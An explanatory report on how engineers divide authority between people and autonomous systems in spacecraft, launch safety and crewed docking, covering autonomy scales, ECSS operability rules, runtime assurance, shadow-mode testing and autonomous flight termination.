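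In 2005, NASA's Johnson Space Center tried the tool on the rendezvous and docking functions of the Crew Exploration Vehicle, the spacecraft it was planning for trips to the space station and the Moon. For each function, the team recorded how people and computers had shared the work on Shuttle flights to the station, obtained a recommended level of autonomy, and rewrote the requirement to specify who had authority. One rewritten requirement had both the crew and the computer perform a task and gave precedence to the computer's result. A requirement written this way is more useful to a contractor than a score. The study produced 21 such requirements, which specialists reviewed at the end.

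Hart then built prototypes of two Decide functions to test whether the recommended levels were right. Both functions were at level 2 on the Shuttle, where people did the ranking with a computer as a tool. FLOAAT recommended level 4 for both.

The first function was to work out how long a crew could delay an engine burn that helps their spacecraft catch up with its target. On the Shuttle, a flight controller did this by running a trajectory program repeatedly, which took at least a few minutes. Hart's prototype used fuzzy logic, a way to program rules with approximate terms such as "slightly too far". The prototype found the answer in about five seconds and recommended one of two ways to fly the delayed burn. A controller could still check the result, so the prototype reached level 4.

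The second was to judge whether to postpone the burn that starts the final approach. The prototype took the spacecraft's predicted position and rated the seriousness of any deviation on a scale up to 10. But a person still had to estimate the accuracy of the navigation data beforehand and weigh the rating against everything else the crew was doing afterwards. Hart concluded that the prototype as a whole remained at level 2. The prototype also gave the maximum rating to some positions within both of the limits it was checking.

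The thesis nevertheless calls FLOAAT's recommendations accurate, a stronger claim than these results support. One of the two prototypes didn't reach the recommended level, and the other's success shows only that level 4 was feasible for its function. Hart thought that function could probably run at a higher level but preferred 4 because users needed time to build trust. To show that 4 was the right choice, he would have needed to compare how well people and software performed at levels 3, 4 and 5, preferably with controllers who had no part in developing the method.

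### One level for a whole spacecraft

Some engineers have instead proposed a single level of autonomy for an entire satellite. Baker and Phillips (2025) modelled the scale in *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* on the car industry's levels of automated driving, and intended it for explaining autonomy to lawmakers, officials and the public.

| Level | What the spacecraft does | What the ground does |
|---|---|---|
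| 0 | Enters safe mode when something goes wrong | Everything else |
| 1 | Reports on its own condition and surroundings | Commands all actions |
| 2 | Forecasts faults and risks and proposes responses | Initiates any response |
| 3 | Responds to faults and risks without approval, and proposes mission plans | Approves the mission plans |
| 4 | Makes and carries out mission plans, and reports the results | Monitors on a regular schedule |
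| 5 | Sets its own mission parameters and plans | Checks occasionally |

A second paper, *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Baker and Phillips, 2025), keeps these six levels and applies them to groups of satellites as well. It also adds a parallel scale for the ground segment, from human operators with ordinary software tools to ground systems that plan and act by themselves.

The second proposal exposes a gap in the first. The spacecraft's level shows whether a decision is made in orbit or on Earth, but telling whether a person makes it also requires the ground system's level. For example, a satellite at level 0 takes all its commands from the ground, but if the ground system is at level 4, software writes and sends those commands, and people only read its reports.

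Level 3 also puts two kinds of function on one scale, assuming that a spacecraft will be free to deal with faults before it is free to change its mission plan. The Fermi telescope does not fit this order. It turns towards gamma-ray bursts without approval, roughly as at level 4, but engineers handled the recovery from its stuck solar panel, as at level 0. A lawmaker who hears that a satellite is at level 3 learns that people approve its mission plans, but may not realise that it could dodge another satellite without approval, because an avoidance manoeuvre counts as a response to a risk.

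Baker and Phillips acknowledge some of these limits. They treat autonomy as a continuous scale and leave the complexity of the spacecraft, its surroundings and its tasks for later work. They also cite research by Hobbs and colleagues that separates a system's level of autonomy from its readiness. A level 5 rating means that a satellite has a great deal of authority, but it isn't evidence that the satellite uses that authority well.

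A single level of autonomy may still be enough for a first conversation with people who don't build spacecraft, but it is too coarse for engineers and regulators, who need to know about particular functions.

### Do people and machines divide the work at all?

Some researchers object to all level scales, including those that rate each function separately, because a scale measures only how much of a task goes to the machine, while automating a task also changes the person's remaining work. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), a literature review on nuclear power plants, notes that heavy automation shifts operators' roles and leaves them needing new kinds of information. Similarly, when the computer carries out the pad abort, the crew no longer has to start it but must understand the computer well enough to know when it is wrong. The number 6.63 does not describe how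 to do this new task.

Scales also give designers little help in deciding what to build. *A Taxonomy of Level of Automation in Intelligent Operational Supervisory Task* finds that traditional scales offer little direct help in dividing up supervisory work, where people can lose track of what the automation is doing. In *System Design Considerations for Human-Automation Function Allocation During Lunar Landing*, Chua (2013) argues more generally that many methods for allocating functions suit only normal operations and offer little guidance for a specific application, so engineers may automate a function without understanding what people need or how the change will affect the mission. She instead ran three experiments on how people choose a landing point, one of them with NASA's Astronaut Office, and used the results to work out what the automation should do.

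Part of this criticism does not apply to NASA's method. Ruscio et al. (2024) group scales by whether they only run from manual to fully automatic or also separate the stages of a decision, and they put NASA's scale in the second group. NASA's questionnaire asks how much training people would need, whether they could find a solution of their own after an override, and whether other functions can run autonomously only if the one being assessed does. These questions cover ways that people and machines depend on each other, but the spreadsheet then reduces the answers to a number and loses the details.

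In *Designing by Degree*, a Dutch team (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) tried to restore those details. They accepted that people and technology depend on each other and that good results come from designing the two together. They kept NASA's eight levels and four classes, but named each level, such as "task delegation" for level 4 and "goal delegation" for level 6, and stated whether the human was in, on or out of the loop. They then used the scale to write "team design patterns", which are reusable descriptions of how people and machines share a job, what each must be able to do and what can go wrong.

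Their test case was a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. They built one interface for level 4 and another for level 6, and two naval experts tried both in a scenario that escalated from low urgency to an acute threat. Neither level was clearly better throughout, so the team wrote a mixed pattern and showed it to two more experts, who also preferred different levels for different stages. In this pattern, the system gathers and interprets data at about level 6, but people can open the detailed data and check its interpretation. The system also ranks the possible actions and explains the ranking, which people can replace with their own. It carries out routine manoeuvres automatically but routes critical ones through a person. Designers can lock a critical task so nobody can switch it to automatic execution during the mission.

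The pattern description also covers risks that a level number alone would leave out. Operators may confuse the modes and misjudge who is in control, or rely too heavily on the system's early interpretation and step in too late. The study cannot show that patterns make operations safer, because it involved four experts and the team says it has not fully evaluated its claims. But it shows that a description of teamwork can start from a level scale, which answers the objection better than another scale would.

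However, the new labels create a problem at level 4. Van Tuijn and colleagues class this level as "in the loop" and call its actions "human-approved", but the system also acts if the time for a veto runs out. An operator who is busy, confused or cut off would therefore count as having approved. NASA's original Act scale puts approval at level 3. The difference between approving an action and failing to veto it matters most for safety-critical and escalatory actions, to which the Dutch pattern assigns level 4.

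## How people keep control of functions they have delegated

People who let a spacecraft act without approval still need to know what it does, set limits on it and, if necessary, take the function back. ECSS-E-ST-70-11C Rev.1, the October 2025 revision of ECSS's operability standard for uncrewed spacecraft, sets detailed rules for this. ECSS expects each mission to select the ones that fit its needs from almost 400 numbered requirements and recommendations, and to add its own. Operators therefore have the controls described below only if their mission kept the relevant rules.

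### Four levels of execution

The standard distinguishes four levels of autonomy for normal operations.

| Level | What the spacecraft does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Follows commands in real time, with a few stored for safety | Control operations as they happen |
| E2 | Carries out a stored schedule | Write the schedule beforehand |
| E3 | Responds to events with stored procedures | Write the procedures and choose what triggers them |
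| E4 | Changes its plan to reach a goal | Set the goal |

The Curiosity rover worked at about E2 when it followed weeks-old plans during the 2019 solar conjunction. Fermi's turn towards a gamma-ray burst fits E3. NASA's *New Onboard Capability to Enable Autonomous Spacecraft Operations* gives another E3 example, in which a spacecraft detects that it has entered a region of stronger radiation and switches off its high-voltage systems to avoid damage.

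These levels don't cover faults, which have their own rules, so even a spacecraft at E1 may put itself into safe mode. ECSS sets specific requirements for the schedules used at E2 and for the procedures and triggers used at E3, but none for re-planning at E4. A spacecraft that writes its own plans therefore has to follow only the general rules for autonomous functions, even though its behaviour will be the hardest to predict.

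### How long the spacecraft must manage alone

The standard leaves several important numbers blank because no single value would suit every mission. Each mission must fill them in during design.

| Value | ECSS guidance for deep space |
|---|---|
| Days of normal operation without contact | Typically the longest solar conjunction plus 10 days |
| Days of survival in safe mode without contact | At least the longest solar conjunction plus 10 days |
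| Shortest reaction time, in hours, that the design may demand of the ground | None |
| The same reaction time during critical phases | None |

The reaction times determine which decisions people can keep. Suppose a mission sets its normal reaction time at 12 hours. If a fault would ruin the battery in three hours, the spacecraft must control the fault itself, because the design may not depend on a faster response from Earth. The 2008 version of the ECSS standard explicitly required engineers to put every control function on board if it needed a faster response than the ground could give. A long reaction time allows an operator to leave the control room unstaffed at night, but it also moves more decisions to the spacecraft.

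The spacecraft must also start a recovery if no telecommand arrives within a set period, in case the fault is on board. For example, it may reconfigure its radio equipment. Operators can change the period during the mission.

### Switches, reports and the chain up to the ground

The standard's most basic requirement for control is that ground operators must be able to enable or disable each autonomous function by command, whether the function does routine work or protects the craft. If a function runs in both normal and safe modes, operators must be able to enable or disable it separately in each.

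Operators can delegate reaction wheel offloading to a spacecraft and still control it. Many spacecraft turn by changing the speed of these spinning wheels, which gradually build up speed until thrusters have to fire so that the wheels can slow down. Under ECSS's rules, the spacecraft may calculate and carry out this offloading by itself only if operators on the ground have authorised it. They can also order it directly, for instance to get it done before a long observation that the thrusters would disturb.

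In normal modes, a function that people have switched off must stay off until they switch it on again, even if the craft changes from one routine mode to another. The 2008 autonomy rules did not include this requirement. The new rule prevents software from quietly undoing a human decision, but it also means that a protective function stays off if an operator forgets to switch it back on. The craft must regularly report which fault monitors and recovery actions are on, which can help operators notice the mistake.

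The craft must also report any autonomous action that changes its configuration or requires a response from the ground. An anomaly report must identify the problem, give the time and include the data that set off the alarm, so engineers can check whether the software interpreted the data correctly.

A spacecraft first tries to fix a fault at the lowest possible level, for example by resending a message that failed to get through. If that doesn't work, the next level takes over, and the highest level is the team on the ground. People therefore mostly receive faults that every automatic response has failed to fix, which are likely to include the ones nobody planned for.

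In 2008, ECSS also required that the ground be able to override any autonomous function. The 2025 version drops this requirement in favour of the off switch. Operators can still achieve the same result by disabling a function and then operating the equipment themselves, because they must be able to command every device individually. On a distant spacecraft, this works only if there is time for both steps. The new wording is easier to test, because engineers can check that a function has an off switch without having to agree on what overriding it would involve.

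### Commands that could end a mission

Some commands need safeguards against operator error. ECSS calls a telecommand critical if it activates a function that could permanently degrade the mission when performed wrongly or at the wrong time. Such a function must require at least two separate commands, one to arm it and one to execute it. The standard's example is a pyrotechnic device, a small explosive charge that might release a folded antenna. Each critical command must also have a second path through the spacecraft that shares no parts with the first, so a single broken component can't block it.

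This two-step rule guards against slips and corrupted messages, but ECSS doesn't require a person to send either command. It requires that stored procedures and event-triggered actions be able to use any command available to the ground, and it mentions using a stored procedure to carry out a critical command that the ground would normally send. Software could therefore both arm and fire the device. If mission planners want a person to make the decision, they have to add a rule that the second command must come from Earth.

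The 2008 version handled several of these matters differently.

| Subject | 2008 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Functions that need two commands | Mission-critical and safety-critical | Mission-critical |
| Critical configuration changes sent from the ground | Craft stores most of them so that people can inspect them before execution | No general rule, but critical data loaded into a register still needs a separate command to take effect |
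| Functions that do permanent harm if the craft fails to perform them | Included among "vital" functions | No separate category |
| Fault management | Two levels: make the craft safe, or also resume operations | No levels; recovery depends on the mission's needs |
| Leaving a protective mode | Only the ground can end survival mode | Only the ground can end safe mode, but the craft can move from survival to safe mode by itself |

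ECSS removed safety-critical functions from the two-step rule without giving a reason in its list of changes. The removal could matter even for uncrewed missions, because technicians work close to explosive devices before launch. Mission teams can put these functions back in the rule when they adapt the standard.

Operators on the ground also have authority to do things that the spacecraft must not do by itself. Software must block any mode change that the spacecraft wasn't designed to make, but operators must be able to force one in exceptional circumstances, such as shutting the spacecraft down permanently at the end of its life. ECSS warns that the safety requirements no longer apply once operators force such a change.

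### A fault during solar conjunction

An imaginary Mars orbiter shows how these rules work together. The Sun is about to block its radio link for 14 days. Following ECSS's guidance, its designers built it to operate normally for 24 days without contact and to survive in safe mode for another 24. Before the blackout, operators load a schedule of observations and set the probe's timer for missing commands to 20 days. If they had left it at seven days, the probe would have started reconfiguring a healthy radio halfway through the blackout.

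On day 6, the probe's star tracker, a camera that works out the probe's orientation from the positions of stars, begins to give false readings. A monitoring program detects this by comparing the tracker with other sensors. Fault protection is not allowed to act on a single sample, so the program waits for several false readings in a row before restarting the tracker. When this doesn't help, it marks the tracker as failed and switches to the spare. If the spare worked, the probe would continue its observations and report the change after the conjunction.

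The spare gives the same false readings. The program can't go back to the first tracker, because ECSS doesn't allow a local recovery to select a unit suspected of having failed. Otherwise the probe might switch between the two forever. The problem therefore passes to the system level. The probe can no longer reliably determine its orientation, which it needs to keep its solar panels in sunlight and its antenna pointed at Earth. ECSS permits safe mode only for faults that affect a critical function of the whole craft, as this one does.

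The probe suspends its schedule, puts its instruments into a safe state and uses simple Sun sensors to turn its panels towards the light. Once this sequence starts, only a high-priority command sent straight to the hardware may interrupt it. The probe then begins transmitting, although no one can receive the signal because of the Sun. The standard requires permanent communication in safe mode, which no design can provide during a conjunction, so the probe must be able to wait. If it had failed to reach a stable safe mode, it would have dropped to survival mode and kept trying to return to safe mode, unless operators had disabled those attempts.

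Contact resumes after day 14, and the probe can stay in safe mode until day 30, so the engineers have 16 days. If the fault had occurred on the first day, they would have had only about 10. The extra 10 days in ECSS's guidance become important in that case.

The engineers download a log of critical events and the record of what triggered safe mode. They see that two star trackers went wrong in the same way and suspect a shared cause. They find an error in the star catalogue that both trackers use, affecting a part of the sky that came into view on day 6. Under the onboard rules, a tracker that gave false readings counted as broken, so the probe had stopped using two working trackers.

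The engineers correct the catalogue, mark both trackers as available again and test them. Then they must decide whether the probe is fit to resume work. Under ECSS's rules, the probe can leave safe mode only on an order from the ground, but after that it must complete the change without further help. Commands whose time passed while the schedule was off don't run when operators switch it back on, so the probe won't carry out observations planned for the week before.

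### Hold points, veto windows and preset limits

Missions can also require a human decision at set points in a sequence. Some craft stop at hold points as they approach a space station, and the 2008 rule added a similar hold by letting people inspect a stored configuration before the craft applied it. This method fails if the craft can't wait safely, perhaps because it is burning propellant to hold its position. The telemetry people relied on for an approval may also be out of date, so the craft should check the conditions again before it acts.

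A veto window keeps the sequence moving, but it must cover the signal's round trip and the time people take to decide. That comes to 70 minutes if the delay is 20 minutes each way and people need half an hour. It also lets the craft act when the link has failed, because people don't know there is an action to veto if the notice never arrives. Engineers can avoid this by starting the countdown only when the ground confirms that it has received the notice. The craft then waits if the notice is lost, but it will still act if the link fails after the confirmation.

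Preset limits don't need a communication link at the moment of action, so they are useful when communication is slow or an enemy is jamming it. Boeing (2026) has prototyped a language model on space-grade hardware that detects unusual behaviour, runs checks and suggests repairs to operators. The company also wants such software to take "limited, tested actions" before contact with the ground resumes. Michelle Parker, a Boeing vice president, says the software could be trained to recognise situations and respond without being pre-programmed.

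A list of permitted actions would limit what the model can do, but not how the model chooses among them. If restarting a radio is on the list, engineers can test the restart thoroughly, but they also need to know how often the model will restart a radio that works. Two permitted actions may be harmful when combined, such as switching to a backup battery and then turning on a heater that drains it. So the limits also have to cover the circumstances, order and frequency of actions. Boeing was still defining its safety rules in January 2026 and has shown only that the software can run on the hardware.

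### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, a system receives real data and makes decisions, but the spacecraft doesn't carry them out. Engineers compare these decisions with those of the people or software in charge. This lets them find mistakes under real conditions without risking the mission.

NASA planned to introduce its ASTRA system in stages on LS-1, a satellite operated by Sidus Space. ASTRA would first monitor the satellite's health and follow the flight while people on the ground checked its results. It would send commands to the flight computer only if Sidus Space agreed, and only after LS-1 had completed its own mission and those of its other payloads, when a mistake would do the owner little harm.

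The last stage is necessary because a system's decisions aren't carried out in shadow mode, so its errors can't build up. Suppose it would have turned the satellite one degree too far. The controller in charge makes the correct turn, so the shadow system makes its next decision with the satellite pointed correctly. If it repeated the error ten times while in command, the satellite could end up ten degrees off, in an orientation the system had never encountered. A trial may also end before a rare fault occurs. Good results in shadow mode are a reason to give a system limited authority, but they can't show how it will behave when it has control.

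### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance, also called "safety filtering", puts a second program between a controller and the equipment it commands. The controller may be a neural network, which learns its behaviour from examples or practice, and engineers can't check how it responds to every possible input. The second program is a much simpler monitor that they can verify. It lets safe commands through and replaces unsafe ones with commands from a backup. Kerianne Hobbs of the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) was the lead author of an introduction to the method published in 2023.

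The monitor has to intervene before the craft reaches the limit. Suppose a telescope must never point within 30 degrees of the Sun. For a turn straight towards the Sun, the monitor can allow the turn to continue only while

*angle to the Sun − (turn rate)² ÷ (2 × braking rate) > 30 degrees*

The second term is the angle the spacecraft turns through while it slows to a stop. If it is turning at 1 degree per second and can reduce that rate by 0.05 degrees per second every second, it needs 10 degrees to stop. The monitor must therefore begin braking when the telescope is 40 degrees from the Sun. If the monitor checks only once a second, it needs another degree of margin.

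This calculation is simple enough to verify, however complicated the network is, but it relies on a correct braking rate. If a worn reaction wheel provides only half the expected force, the craft needs 20 degrees to stop, and a telescope that starts braking at 40 degrees will swing to within 20 degrees of the Sun. A false reading from the Sun sensor could also make the monitor fail, especially if the network uses that sensor too. Limits can also conflict. Turning the telescope away from the Sun might take the solar panels out of the light, so people have to decide beforehand which to protect first. And the monitor prevents only the kinds of harm its designers set limits for, so a network could waste a whole day's observations without breaking a rule.

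### A neural network steers a satellite

AFRL (2026) announced in July that a neural network had controlled the orientation of a CubeSat, a small satellite built from standard units, hundreds of miles above the Earth. Its engineers trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which software practises a task and receives rewards for good results. They tested it in simulation and the laboratory, then uploaded it to the satellite. According to AFRL, the network steered the satellite to its objective and avoided hazardous conditions without human intervention, all within a single orbit, which takes less than two hours at that height.

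AFRL tested two kinds of safeguard on the same flight. "Watchdogs" detect when the network is approaching a situation in which nobody has verified its behaviour, so that a backup system can take over. "Guardrails", a form of runtime assurance, monitor the satellite's state and the network's commands and intervene near preset boundaries. Both ran in shadow mode, so the network had real control while the new safeguards only recorded what they would have done.

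The flight is good evidence that a neural network trained on Earth can control a real satellite's orientation for a short time. Space Daily reports that a team from Würzburg, Germany, had already tested such a network, trained by reinforcement learning, on its satellite InnoCube in 2025.

AFRL says the basic capabilities of neural network control are "now proven in orbit", which is a broad claim for one short demonstration. In its announcement, AFRL gives no figures for pointing accuracy, the number of turns or how a conventional controller would have performed, and mentions no trial with a failed sensor or wheel. A single orbit is also too short to reveal rare errors. "Without human intervention" means only that nobody stepped in, and doesn't show whether operators had a link that would have let them.

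There is even less evidence that the safeguards work. Their records may show how often the safeguards would have interrupted a network that was working well, which would help engineers reduce false alarms. The records can't show that a guardrail would take control in time or that the backup would keep the satellite steady afterwards. AFRL could test both by setting an artificial boundary well inside the real one, steering the network towards it and letting the guardrail take over.

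## Launch, crewed flight and docking

For decades, rockets have carried a safety system that can destroy them if they stray towards people. On many rockets, a computer now operates this system without human approval, although a mistake could kill bystanders. Astronauts can override much of their spacecraft's automation, and a spacecraft approaching the International Space Station needs permission to continue at several points. The oversight differs because a docking spacecraft can usually stop and wait, unlike a rocket during launch, and because people may notice something that no preset rule covers.

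### How a computer ends a flight

In the older arrangement, a safety officer on the ground tracks the rocket and, if it crosses a limit, sends a radio command that shuts down the engines or fires explosives to break the rocket up. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches in the United States, once wrote its rules for this arrangement. A 2008 edition of those rules required equipment that would transmit the command when a "flight safety official" initiated it.

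An autonomous flight safety system makes the check and gives the command on board. The FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021), a guide for launch operators, covers the elements of such a system, which works roughly like this:

1. Navigation sensors, such as GPS receivers, supply the rocket's position and velocity.
2. The computer works out the instantaneous impact point, which is where the rocket would come down if its engines stopped at that moment.
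3. It compares this point with boundaries that people drew on a map before launch. It may also check other readings, such as how fast the rocket is rotating.
4. If valid data show that the rocket has crossed a limit, the computer ends the flight.
5. If all tracking data stop, the computer starts a countdown and ends the flight if the data have not returned when it reaches zero.

A simplified calculation, which ignores the air and the curvature of the Earth, shows how quickly the impact point can move:

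*distance to impact point = horizontal speed × time to fall*

*time to fall = (upward speed + √(upward speed² + 2 × gravity × height)) ÷ gravity*

If the engines stopped on a rocket 50 kilometres up, climbing at 1,000 metres a second and travelling horizontally at 1,500, it would land about 245 seconds later, some 370 kilometres further on. If the engines instead keep adding 20 metres a second to its horizontal speed every second, the impact point moves forward by almost five kilometres a second.

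According to *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable*, a Mobility Engineering trade article about a commercial autonomous unit, a safety officer has 2.5 seconds to interpret the data and decide. In that time, the impact point in the example would move about 12 kilometres. Engineers therefore have to place the limit further from the people it protects, which leaves the rocket less room to fly.

The FAA notes that hardware delays are typically less than a second, while the human delay is usually the longest and is hard to predict. Officers tend to take longer if the rocket looked healthy until it failed. Some train to act before the rocket crosses the limit, which removes the delay but requires them to anticipate the violation.

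Some limits work like gates, which a rocket may pass only if it meets certain conditions. Before a rocket flies over a populated coast, for example, the system checks whether readings such as tank pressure and acceleration are within their expected ranges. If they aren't, it ends the flight while the debris can still fall into the sea. An important test at the last gate before orbit is whether the rocket can reach an orbit with a lowest point above 70 nautical miles (130 kilometres). Operators normally switch off the destruct function shortly before the rocket reaches orbit, so that an accidental firing can't leave debris there.

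Missing data pose a harder problem, because the computer can't distinguish a broken rocket from a healthy one with a broken sensor. While the rocket is on course, the FAA advises operators to make the countdown to ending the flight long enough to outlast ordinary dropouts. If the rocket was already outside the limits of a useful mission when the data stopped, the system should normally end the flight at once. If it was over a populated area, the system should wait until a rocket flying normally would have passed, because destroying a healthy rocket there would endanger the people below.

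The limits protect the public rather than the mission. In January 2018 an Ariane 5 took off in the wrong direction, which the FAA attributes to a wrong software input. A rocket with this kind of error can otherwise be working normally. Under the FAA's approach, it may continue if it can still achieve something useful and the risk along its new path stays within the legal limit.

### Who sets the limits

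The launch operator derives the limits from simulations of normal and failed flights. Its licence application must describe how the system will evaluate each rule and give the numerical criteria. The operator demonstrates its method to the FAA on a representative mission and then uses that method for each flight, so the FAA doesn't have to recalculate the limits itself every time.

Rockets that launch from military ranges face a further check. NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) examined the only autonomous flight termination system that the US Space Force had approved at the time. The system has a shared core program, a "wrapper" that fits the program to a particular rocket, and a file of mission rules. Documents listed on Vandenberg Space Force Base's *Flight Termination System* page include test cases for validating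 that file and requirements for the display that safety staff watch on launch day. The staff can therefore still monitor the rocket, but they no longer have to send the command to terminate its flight.

US regulations require operators to protect the public but don't prescribe autonomy. They use a measure called conditional expected casualties, the average number of people a failure would kill or seriously injure. A value of 0.01 means one casualty per hundred failures. The following rules apply where the operator can't control who is present.

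| Conditional expected casualties | Flight safety system required |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.001 | None to guard against this kind of event |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | One that meets the general standard for safety-critical systems |
| Above 0.01 | A "highly reliable" one |

An operator can also avoid the requirement if the FAA accepts that the vehicle has proved reliable enough. An operator may assume that a highly reliable system works 99.9% of the time but must still count the risk from the remaining 0.1%. A draft circular in the Federal Register (2025) keeps these thresholds and calls the lesser grade a "reduced reliability" system.

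These rules belong to Part 450, a set of regulations that took effect in 2021. *Workshop on Advisory Circular (AC) §450.108-1 Flight Abort Rule Development* (Larson, Ricketson and Wilde, 2021) explained to launch companies that Part 450 replaced several sections of detailed instructions with one based on performance, and no longer requires a flight safety system on every mission. FAA (2026) announced in March that all its launch licensing now falls under Part 450. The operators of Falcon 9, Electron, Vulcan, New Shepard and other rockets had switched to it by the March 9 deadline.

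The Eastern and Western Ranges, in Florida and California, required their users to switch to autonomous systems by October 1, 2025, according to Vandenberg Space Force Base. SpaceX's Falcon 9 had relied on one since 2017, and Rocket Lab's Electron also uses one. Marzolf, a systems engineer at Colorado State University, calls them standard equipment in space launches (2025).

### Why the safety officer could leave the loop

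People near a launch never agreed to the risk, but regulators and ranges could accept a computer that terminates flights because people had already made most of the decisions. The FAA expects clear rules for termination before any flight, whether a person or a computer applies them. An officer who sends the termination command when a rocket's predicted impact point crosses a set line is only carrying out those rules, and a computer can do that faster.

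A traditional rule gives the officer one power that a computer lacks, which is to end a flight that is "obviously erratic" even if it hasn't crossed a numerical limit. The FAA values this rule as a precaution against failures nobody foresaw, but doesn't let operators rely on it for failures they could have foreseen. It considers having enough numerical rules "a far more reliable solution", both for safety and for the mission. Researchers could test this engineering judgement by giving officers and computers the same simulated failures, including some that the rules don't cover, and counting how often each destroys a healthy rocket or spares a dangerous one.

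Wrongly destroying an uncrewed rocket over empty ocean loses an expensive machine, while failing to destroy one that is heading for a city could kill many people. Designers can therefore set the system to destroy the rocket when in doubt, provided they keep the limits away from shipping lanes and air corridors. The people in charge can also stop the countdown at any point before liftoff.

The ranges had motives besides safety, and Vandenberg cites resiliency, cost and capacity. An autonomous system needs fewer ground transmitters and specialised staff, so a range can support more launches for less money. That is a good reason to automate, but it doesn't make the public safer.

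The first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship, in April 2023, showed that a correct decision to destroy a rocket can be carried out too slowly. The rocket lost control, and its autonomous system "automatically issued a destruct command", according to SpaceX. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, said afterwards that the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up. A safety officer's command would have been just as slow to work if it had set off the same explosives, so SpaceX had to fix the equipment that carried out the decision.

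### A destruct system with people on board

Carrying a crew changes how designers weigh the risk that a destruct system fails to fire against the risk that it fires needlessly. On an uncrewed rocket, they may let an unrecoverable software fault trigger destruction because they worry more about a failure to fire. On a crewed rocket, NASA requires that no single fault be able to destroy the vehicle. It also requires engineers to consider what people should be able to see, command and override during launch.

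The precautions must also last longer when astronauts are aboard. The Space Force requires a switch that arms the destruct system, but the switch can be part of the ground equipment and no longer be used once workers have left the launch site (NASA, 2023). This protects the workers but not the astronauts, who remain near the explosives throughout the ascent.

The system also has to delay destroying the rocket so that the crew has time to escape. In the earlier example, a three-second delay would let the impact point travel another 15 kilometres. The FAA tells operators to include any such delay when they set their limits. Engineers can protect both the crew and people on the ground by placing the limits further from populated areas, but this ends some flights sooner.

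### What NASA's human-rating rules give the crew

NASA certifies vehicles for its astronauts under *Human-Rating Requirements for Space Systems*. The 2017 version, which NASA's 2024 bulletin on flight termination cites, divides authority among the crew, ground control and the computer.

| Subject | Requirement | Exception or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Override | The crew can override high-level automation, including an automatic abort | Only when the change to manual control won't itself cause a catastrophe |
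| Manual control | The crew can steer the spacecraft and control its attitude | Not required while climbing through the atmosphere if structural and heating limits cancel out the benefit |
| Launch abort | The system starts an abort automatically when it detects an impending catastrophe | The crew and ground control must also be able to start one |
| Range destruct command | The command automatically starts the crew's escape | Destruction must wait long enough for the escape to succeed |

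The requirement for manual control has exceptions for phases of flight when a pilot has too little time to think. A rocket climbing through thick air at high speed can break up if it turns slightly too far, so a pilot who took over could do more harm than good. In orbit, a pilot usually has time to think, so the requirement applies in full.

Abort rules let any of three parties start an escape because, in some emergencies, only one of them may be able to. In September 1983, a Soviet Soyuz rocket caught fire on the launch pad with two cosmonauts aboard. The fire had burned through control cables, and two controllers had to act together to send the escape command by radio. The capsule escaped seconds before the rocket exploded. In October 2018, a booster struck the core of another Soyuz about two minutes after launch, and the escape system pulled the crew clear automatically. The 2018 escape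 is closer to what NASA's engineers had in mind in 2003 when they rated carrying out a pad abort as a job for the computer.

An override is most useful when the automation has misread the situation. On July 29, 1985, faulty temperature sensors caused the Space Shuttle Challenger's computers to shut down one of its three main engines nearly six minutes after launch. Sensors on a second engine then began to fail. Jenny Howard, an engineer in Mission Control, recognised that the sensors were probably at fault and had the crew disable the automatic shutdown. Challenger reached a lower orbit than planned on the two remaining engines. The computers had followed their rule correctly, and only a person could recognise that it no longer suited the situation. Howard could intervene because she had seconds rather than milliseconds to act and a good link to the crew.

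Manual control helps less when the equipment is failing. In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner lost several thrusters as it approached the space station on its first crewed flight. Its commander, Butch Wilmore, took manual control and kept the craft near the station, but he could use only the thrusters that still worked. Ground controllers restarted most of the failed ones, and Starliner then docked automatically. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) reports that NASA later put the flight in its most serious category of mishap and blamed its own leadership and culture as well as the hardware.

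NASA tested manual piloting of its Orion spacecraft on Artemis II, the crewed flight around the Moon in April 2026. Some hours after launch, while still in Earth orbit, the astronauts flew Orion by hand close to the spent upper stage of their rocket, without trying to dock. On later missions Orion must dock with other spacecraft. A computer will normally fly the approach, but the crew must be able to take over. The test let NASA check how the real spacecraft handled at close range, which a simulator can only estimate. This was a single test with a spacecraft that was working properly, so it provides little evidence about a takeover after a failure like Starliner's.

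### Approaching the space station

Docking allows more human control than launch because an approaching spacecraft can match the station's motion around the Earth and wait while people investigate a problem. It can often wait for minutes or hours, but not indefinitely, because it uses propellant and may lose good lighting or communications.

SpaceX's Crew Dragon normally flies the whole approach automatically. Two imaginary boundaries surround the station: an "approach ellipsoid" about four kilometres long, and inside it a "keep-out sphere" that reaches 200 metres from the station. On a typical approach to the station's forward port, Dragon needs a decision at the following points.

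| Dragon's position | What the teams must approve |
|---|---|
| Outside the approach ellipsoid | Entering it |
| About 400 metres below the station | Moving round to the front |
| About 220 metres in front | Entering the keep-out sphere |
| About 20 metres in front | Docking |

SpaceX's controllers in California run Dragon, and NASA's controllers in Houston are responsible for the station. Before each step, they confirm that the spacecraft, the station and the crew are ready, then give a "go" or "no-go". Dragon doesn't have to stop at a point if it has already received the "go". Between points, people are on the loop, and the crew or controllers can order Dragon to hold, retreat or break off the approach.

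In March 2023, a Dragon carrying four people stopped 20 metres from the station because a sensor indicated a problem with one of its docking hooks. Engineers checked other data, concluded that the hook was in the right position, and sent up software that made the computer ignore the sensor. The craft then docked. Acting alone, the computer could have abandoned a safe docking or, under a more permissive rule, gone ahead even if the hook really was stuck. The hold gave engineers time to find out whether the hook or the sensor was at fault.

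A spacecraft still needs automatic protection at a hold point, because from 20 metres away it can close the distance before a team finishes discussing a fault. Dragon must be able to detect a dangerous approach and back away by itself. People decide whether to begin the next stage, while the automation deals with sudden danger.

### The DART collision

In 2005 NASA flew a rendezvous without any such human decisions. The Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology (DART, not the 2022 mission that struck an asteroid) was meant to find MUBLCOM, an old military communications satellite, and manoeuvre around it for several hours. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* explains that DART could not receive commands from the ground, which its designers considered consistent with its purpose of demonstrating autonomy.

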